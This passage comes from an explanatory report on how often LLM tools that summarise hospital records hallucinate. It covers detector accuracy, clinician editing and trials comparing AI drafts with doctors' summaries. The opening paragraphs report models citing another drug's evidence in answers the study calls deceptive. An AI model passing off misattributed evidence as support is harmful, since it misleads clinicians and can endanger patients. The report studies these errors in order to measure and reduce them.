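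Removing the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents stopped the models from misattributing it, but they still failed, and all of the failures were then inventions. The models seem to have given an answer whether or not they had the right evidence, using another drug's evidence when it was available.

Checking whether the cited evidence concerns the right drug worked far better, with a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 98.7%. At those rates, the check would catch about 57 of the 58 deceptive answers implied by the 7.8% figure and raise about two false alarms. Caruzzo and colleagues report that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check.

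#### Another patient or another admission

The preprint covers drugs and diseases, so its rates can't be applied to mix-ups between patients. Rows also make it easier to check which patient the data belongs to, because the patient's number is normally a column in the table. If a model's query omits the condition `patient_id = 17`, the database may return other patients' doses, but a line of ordinary code can reject them before they reach the model. Notes are harder to check because a sentence in the right patient's record may describe someone else, such as a mother with a penicillin allergy.

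The evidence can also come from the wrong hospital stay. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark that uses patients' discharge summaries, creates some of its wrong answers by attributing a correct clinical fact to a different admission. If the invented patient had also been in hospital in 2024, a normal creatinine from that stay could appear in a summary of this one. The value, the test and the patient would all be right, so a checker would have to compare the dates to notice the error.

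Sometimes the evidence concerns the right patient or drug but answers a slightly different question. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) gives the example of a search for whether antibiotics cause colon cancer. The response began with "yes" and described a slight increase in risk, although the studies had found only an association. Giving 10:30 as the time of the first vancomycin dose is the same kind of error.

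### AI-written text as evidence

Language models now write some of the notes that later models retrieve. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 31.5% of hospitals in the United States had deployed generative AI in clinical work and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. The text these tools generate stays in patients' histories. HLTH (2026), a health-technology outlet, argues that AI tools may therefore amplify errors from earlier AI outputs when they summarise a record, but it does not measure this effect.

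He and colleagues tested the effect of training models on AI-written clinical text. They trained a model on real clinical text, had it write new text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the process. By the fourth round, the vocabulary of the radiology reports had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses and fractures had disappeared from the sample. The design was deliberately extreme, since after the first round the models trained only on AI-written text. The experiment shows what can happen to future models. A model that only retrieves an AI-written summary doesn't lose its vocabulary, but it can repeat a false claim about a specific patient.

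There seems to be no published measurement of how often false claims carry over from one summary of a patient's record to the next, but they could accumulate. Suppose each new summary adds one false claim and repeats a share *c* of those in the previous summary. The number of false claims per summary then approaches 1/(1 − *c*). If half carry over, the number approaches two. If 90% carry over, it reaches about 6.5 by the tenth summary and eventually approaches ten.

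A checker that uses earlier summaries as evidence would flag only the new claim each time. It would report one error per summary while the true number rose towards ten. To find the errors repeated from earlier summaries, it would have to exclude AI-written text from the evidence, which is possible only if the record marks who or what wrote each entry.

Doctors who correct the drafts would slow this accumulation, but nobody can say by how much without measuring it. Laboratory results are less exposed because they normally come from the laboratory's own systems. Other rows in the record could be at risk as agents begin to write to it, as they did in half of the MedAgentBench tasks. A drug order based on a false claim in an old summary would then seem to support that claim, just as the invented allergy would seem confirmed once someone copied it into the allergy list.

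## Error rates and clinician review in hospitals

The number of false claims from a model that reach a patient's permanent record depends on how many are in its drafts and how many a doctor removes. Hospitals have started to measure both. About half of American acute care hospitals were using generative AI built into their record software by the end of 2025 (Idem Labs, *Activated, Not Audited*, 2026). Epic, the leading supplier of that software, reports that its chart summaries are used more than 16 million times a month (cited in Heymann, 2026).

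### ChatEHR's error count

ChatEHR at Stanford loads both notes and structured records, mostly in FHIR format, from the period and data types that the doctor selects. In a third of sessions, doctors loaded every available type, including laboratory results, drug orders and records from other hospitals. The model is instructed to use only the loaded data and, if it can't find an answer, to say that the information is either absent from the data or may lie outside the chosen period. This is a sensible precaution because doctors could otherwise assume that information is missing from the record when their own selection excluded it.

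Shah and colleagues checked a tenth of the conversations held between 9 September and 1 December 2025. The sample included 719 summaries, which averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each, or 2.33 unsupported claims in total. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged about four. The average was similar, at 2.49, for 447 summaries in a July 2025 pilot. The main errors mentioned earlier (the order of events, numeric values and who did what) come from a manual review in that pilot, so the mix may have changed since.

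An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the counts. The software split each summary into 500-character passages and retrieved up to 200 similar passages from the record for each one. The judge decided whether the retrieved passages supported every clinically relevant fact in the summary passage and explained its verdict in one or two sentences. Another prompt sorted the problems named in these explanations into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

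This procedure can undercount or overcount errors. A two-sentence explanation may leave out the third or fourth error in a passage. The judge may also have marked some true claims as unsupported because the evidence wasn't among the 200 passages it received. Those passages total only about 25,000 tokens, while nearly two-thirds of queries to ChatEHR loaded more than 120,000.

Doctors who rated ChatEHR's summaries of a patient's history gave 73% of them a thumbs-up. Many of the flagged errors may have been trivial or false alarms, or the doctors may not have noticed them. Only about 5% of users gave any feedback, so the ratings aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

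### Epic's summaries at seven hospitals

Epic's IP Insights summarises a hospital patient's notes. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated it across a seven-hospital system in a preprint from August 2026, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. On average, it used 5.8% of the patient's available notes.

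Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, and it does make omissions likely. But the percentage alone doesn't show how much the summaries missed, because hospital notes repeat one another and many describe routine care. A tool that read only the latest progress note might miss much more after a complicated week than after a quiet day.

The tool was also inconsistent. The researchers compared 385 pairs of summaries, each an original and a regenerated version, and only 37.9% of the pairs were equivalent in meaning. A doctor who had checked one version would therefore have to check the next from the beginning.

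The team built an agent to count errors by splitting the summaries into atomic claims and looking for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where its verdicts matched physicians' on 96.95% of 295 claims. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims.

Although agreement was high, the nine disagreements could noticeably change the estimated error rate. If disagreements were as frequent in the other summaries, the true error rate would be about 8.7% if all nine were false alarms and about 14.8% if all were missed errors. The range is wider after allowing for chance, since a sample of 295 claims is compatible with a disagreement rate of nearly 6%. The claims also came from only five summaries, which may not have included the kinds of record that confuse the agent most. The true rate could therefore be well above or below one in eight,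 though a rate far below 6% seems unlikely unless those five summaries were unusually easy to check.

In the survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification. An average summary had about 60 claims, and the agent flagged seven of them.

### Why the two rates can't be compared

ChatEHR averaged 2.33 errors per summary, while 11.79% of the claims in Epic's summaries were flagged. Epic's rate works out to seven flagged claims per summary, three times ChatEHR's figure, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because ChatEHR summaries can be much shorter, depending on what the doctor asked for. If the average ChatEHR summary had 20 claims, 2.33 errors would be 11.7% of them, almost the same as Epic's rate. With 60 claims, the rate would be 3.9%.

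Epic's and ChatEHR's figures would not be comparable even with a common denominator, because the two teams also measured different things. Epic's team used an agent that judged each atomic claim, while ChatEHR's used a judge that looked at whole passages and named the faults it found. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, found the same difficulty across its field and attributed it to incompatible denominators, tasks and comparisons.

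### False alarms at Duke

Duke's Scout reads notes, rows and uploaded documents. Gao and colleagues used an LLM judge to check its output on 70 tasks and counted 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. They then went through every claim in five of the outputs by hand:

| Result for 187 claims | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the claim | 17 | 9.1% |
| Human review found the claim unsupported | 6 | 3.2% |
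| Claim was factually wrong | 4 | 2.1% |

Eleven of the 17 flags were false alarms. The judge sometimes missed evidence in the chart that Scout had cited correctly, and sometimes marked a fair paraphrase as an error. Of the six unsupported claims, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The others included outdated findings that a later document contradicted, and symptoms listed under the wrong heading. The reviewers found related content in the chart for every claim. All 170 claims that the judge accepted were supported.

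The judge was right about 176 of the 187 claims (94%), even though two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Epic's detector could have the same weakness despite its 97% agreement, but to a lesser degree. If it flagged 12% of its 295 validation claims, or about 35, at most nine of those flags could have been wrong.

ChatEHR's count of unsupported claims may also be inflated. Gao and colleagues took their prompts from evaluations of similar tools, and if only six in 17 of ChatEHR's flagged claims were unsupported, its average would fall from 2.33 to about 0.8 per summary. This is only an illustration, because Stanford used a different judge and the five Duke outputs were unusual, accounting for a third of all flags in the 70 tasks.

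The judge was a side experiment alongside a randomised trial. Seven senior physicians wrote tasks based on real charts, such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Twenty clinicians each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record system alone. The physicians scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method the clinicians had used.

Scout cut the average time from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Completeness was 0.84 points higher, which is probably a real difference. Participants had to verify Scout's output, so the trial tested Scout and a person working together. They rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of facts they didn't find themselves.

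### What doctors change and what they miss

Doctors are supposed to correct the errors that all these systems make. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied such corrections at NYU Langone in New York in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They had an Epic tool, which worked mainly from notes, draft the hospital course for 100 admissions of four to eight days. The hospital course is the part of the discharge summary that VeriFact also checks. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both the AI draft and the summary that the patient's own clinicians had written, without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read each chart and three minutes to improve each text.

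The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the clinicians' texts. Part of this gap arises because the AI drafts were a quarter longer, so the same number of edits makes up a smaller share of the text. The average number of characters changed, 617 in the AI drafts and 782 in the clinicians' texts, was not clearly different.

Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions in 200 evaluations. They found the AI-based texts more complete, but also more prone to invented or erroneous statements:

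| Which edited text had fewer such errors | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' text | 52 |
| No difference | 129 |
| AI text | 19 |

Most of the 52 evaluations that favoured the clinicians' text did so only slightly. The senior doctors traced many of the errors to awkward wording and a wrong order of events. The notes were too long for the model's input, so the tool worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can read more at once and don't need this workaround.

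Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes the errors as faults in the AI drafts, but the senior doctors saw and rated the drafts only after a resident had corrected them. Light editing may mean that a draft was good or that the resident overlooked its mistakes. The study can't show which, because nobody counted the errors before the editing began.

A randomised trial in a children's emergency department did compare drafts with final documents. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes the results, which appeared as a preprint in October 2026. An open model running on the hospital's own computers drafted discharge documents for one group of children, and staff assembled them from standard templates for the other. The model apparently worked from written notes, since it had to expand their abbreviations.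 In the 58 AI-assisted documents that the researchers analysed, doctors dealt with the errors as follows:

| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 |

Doctors removed 82% of the additions but only 27% of the wrong expansions. An addition describes something that the doctor, who has just seen the child, knows didn't happen. A wrong expansion often replaces a familiar abbreviation with a plausible medical term. For instance, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

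The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors remained. A hospital that monitored only how often doctors made changes would therefore have overestimated how carefully they were reviewing. None of the discrepancies in the physicians' final records, with or without AI, was serious. However, the trial included only 58 AI-assisted documents, so it could have missed serious errors that occur in one document out of 20.

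Editing can also make an AI draft less complete. In a South Korean study reported by JUCM, six emergency physicians worked on 50 cases. Their handwritten notes scored 4.03 out of 5 for completeness and the AI drafts scored 4.34, but the drafts' score fell to 4.23 after the physicians edited them. The physicians may have cut details that they considered unnecessary but the graders did not. The edited notes still scored higher than the handwritten ones for correctness, at 4.38 against 4.20.

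The registered CLEAN trial should help separate a model's errors from those that remain after review. According to Veeva's *The Accuracy and Efficacy of Large Language Model Written Hospital Course Summaries*, the trial will compare standard summaries with AI versions edited by specialists. Its secondary analyses include AI versions edited by residents.

### Drafts in daily use on a Stanford ward

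MedAgentBrief, a separate system at Stanford, writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest daily progress note, revises it against the other progress notes in date order, and adds citations. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* found that it captured more of the important facts than a single prompt did, whichever model ran it, though at a higher cost. The comparison used a panel of language models as judges.

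*Physician Reported Safety Outcomes AI Generated Hospital Course* describes a ward where doctors received AI-generated drafts of the hospital course every night from August to October 2025. The doctors used AI text for 219 of 384 discharges and gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25 of these, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 could have done no harm even without editing, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* adds that two investigators reviewed this last draft and concluded that it posed no risk.

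The drafts typically left out plans for stable long-term conditions and doubts about a diagnosis, or mentioned details without stressing them enough. These problems matter less than a missing penicillin allergy. The doctors knew the patients, which helped them notice gaps that an outsider would have missed.

But the 100 drafts were not a random sample. Doctors commented on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't. If they rejected some drafts because of errors, most of those errors are missing from the figures. The doctors also didn't have to check every claim, so a plausible false statement could have gone unreported, like the wrong abbreviations in the emergency department.

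Their impressions of time saved were also unreliable. More than 65% thought the drafts saved time, and nearly a third estimated a saving of more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving was 2.9 minutes, which could have been due to chance.

Physicians using an earlier Epic tool, which read only notes, likewise reported far more omissions than other errors. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments on 147 summaries at UC San Diego. Physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors five times. In one case, the summary described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist's note called it severe. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, and physicians complained about technical limits of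 this kind in 27 comments.

### When AI drafts beat doctors' summaries

The comparison most favourable to AI comes from London, where Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write discharge summaries for past stays at five hospital sites. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes the model's input as information from the electronic patient record, which could include both structured data and notes. Twelve doctors who regularly write such summaries assessed 645 AI drafts and 649 clinicians' summaries without knowing which were which. They would have approved 92% of the AI drafts with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

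Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that the AI drafts also seemed safer. Potential harm from missing or incorrect information scored 3 or more in 26.2% of the AI drafts, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For the plans after discharge, the shares were 26.8% and 51.5%.

The doctors would have approved 92% of the drafts, but 26.2% had a high harm score, so at least 18% of the drafts had dangerous errors and would still have been approved. A minor edit might have removed the danger, but the study can't show how often the doctors would have made that edit, because they were reviewing old cases and nobody used the drafts to send a patient home.

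In contrast, the UCSF comparison described earlier found more errors in the AI summaries (2.9 per summary) than in the physicians' (1.8). GPT-4 had received the patients' daily progress notes. Healthcare Innovation reports that GPT-4's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' were just as likely to contain hallucinations. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true but missing from the notes, as in the VeriFact study. The reviewers had no overall preference.

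*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a comparison of 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital. In each pair, a physician wrote one summary and an AI tool built into the record system generated the other. Eight clinicians rated them without knowing which was which. The tool's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. The two reviewers of each summary both trusted it for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the tool's.

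Here are the main studies side by side:

| Study | Comparison | Who judged | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Unedited drafts with clinicians' summaries | 12 blinded doctors | More approvals, lower potential harm |
| Duke | Tasks done with and without Scout | 7 blinded senior physicians | Similar accuracy, more complete |
| Stanford ward | None | Doctors treating the patients | 88 of 100 drafts judged harmless |
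| Dutch hospital | Automated with physicians' summaries | 8 blinded clinicians | Equally correct, less complete |
| NYU Langone | Edited drafts with edited clinicians' texts | 8 blinded senior doctors | More complete, more false statements |
| UCSF | Unedited drafts with physicians' summaries | 22 blinded senior physicians | More errors, no overall preference |
| Children's emergency department | Drafts with the final documents | The trial's researchers | 20 of 44 draft errors remained |

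Much of the disagreement between London and UCSF probably comes from differences in the human summaries. In London, nearly half of these scored 3 or more for potential harm, so the AI drafts could do much better even though a quarter of them still had a high score. At UCSF, the model was compared with hospitalists, doctors who specialise in the care of inpatients. A better model is unlikely to explain the London result, since GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model.

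The judges also had different tasks. A doctor deciding whether to approve a summary can accept an error that takes seconds to fix, while a reviewer who counts errors has to record it. The two methods could therefore rank the same texts differently.

The length of the hospital stay also matters. Half of the patients in London stayed three days or less, and a short stay has fewer events for a model to omit or put in the wrong order. The admissions at NYU Langone lasted at least four days, and the tool there had to condense the notes repeatedly.

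The review conditions may explain why accuracy stayed high at Duke but fell at NYU Langone. Scout's users had citations and could take as long as they needed, whereas the residents had three minutes and no links to the sources. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test. NYU Langone has since added a link from each fact to the original note and plans a randomised trial, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

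### Mayo Clinic and links to the source

The Mayo Clinic makes the strongest claim for linking facts to their sources. VentureBeat reports that linking every fact this way eliminated nearly all of the clinic's retrieval-related hallucinations in tasks other than diagnosis. An early version made mistakes such as getting a patient's age wrong. The system now checks each summary much as VeriFact does, against documents that include laboratory data and imaging reports.

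The method is plausible, but the article gives no error rate from before or after the change. It relies on a statement by Matthew Callstrom, a Mayo executive who leads the work. "Nearly all" could mean a fall from 10% to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%. The claim also covers only retrieval errors, not omissions, which have no sentence to link and which doctors reported most often at Stanford and UC San Diego.

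Scout's errors show another limit of checking linked sources. When a claim repeats an outdated finding, a doctor who follows the link will find that the old document supports it.

Links also help only if doctors open them. According to epocrates, no doctor reported a citation error in MedAgentBrief's drafts, but this could mean that the citations were right or that few doctors checked them. Shah and colleagues recommend that hospitals track how often users view the source documents, because people may check less as they get used to a tool. Penn Medicine's Chart Hero, which searches notes, images and scanned documents, also adds citations. *Chart Hero* so far reports results on use and satisfaction, with 68% positive feedback, but no error rate.

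### Rows in daily use

Most of these results come from systems that mainly read notes. ChatEHR and Scout also read rows, but their published error counts don't separate claims based on rows from claims based on notes.

Two pilots that Stanford ran in 2024, before ChatEHR's chat window existed, allow a rough comparison between summarising notes and summarising structured data. One summarised a year of notes for an ear, nose and throat clinic, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. The other drafted nurses' end-of-shift summaries from drug entries, measurements and flowsheets (charts of vital signs and other regular observations), and only one in eight was usable. The pilots don't prove that structured data is harder to summarise, because the tasks and readers differed, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the nursing version needed better prompts and context. But access to exact values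 and times was not enough to make most of the nursing summaries usable.

A group of hospitals in Taiwan stopped using a language model to report vital signs in the notes nurses pass on at the end of a shift. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that, during testing, the model sometimes added an average body temperature that appeared nowhere in the record. Even a correct average could hide a fever, since readings of 38.6 °C and 36.4 °C average 37.5 °C, which looks harmless. The developers told the model not to introduce new values and required a nurse to confirm every note, but they considered the remaining risk unacceptable. The software now displays vital signs directly from the record, and the model summarises only narrative material such as radiology reports.
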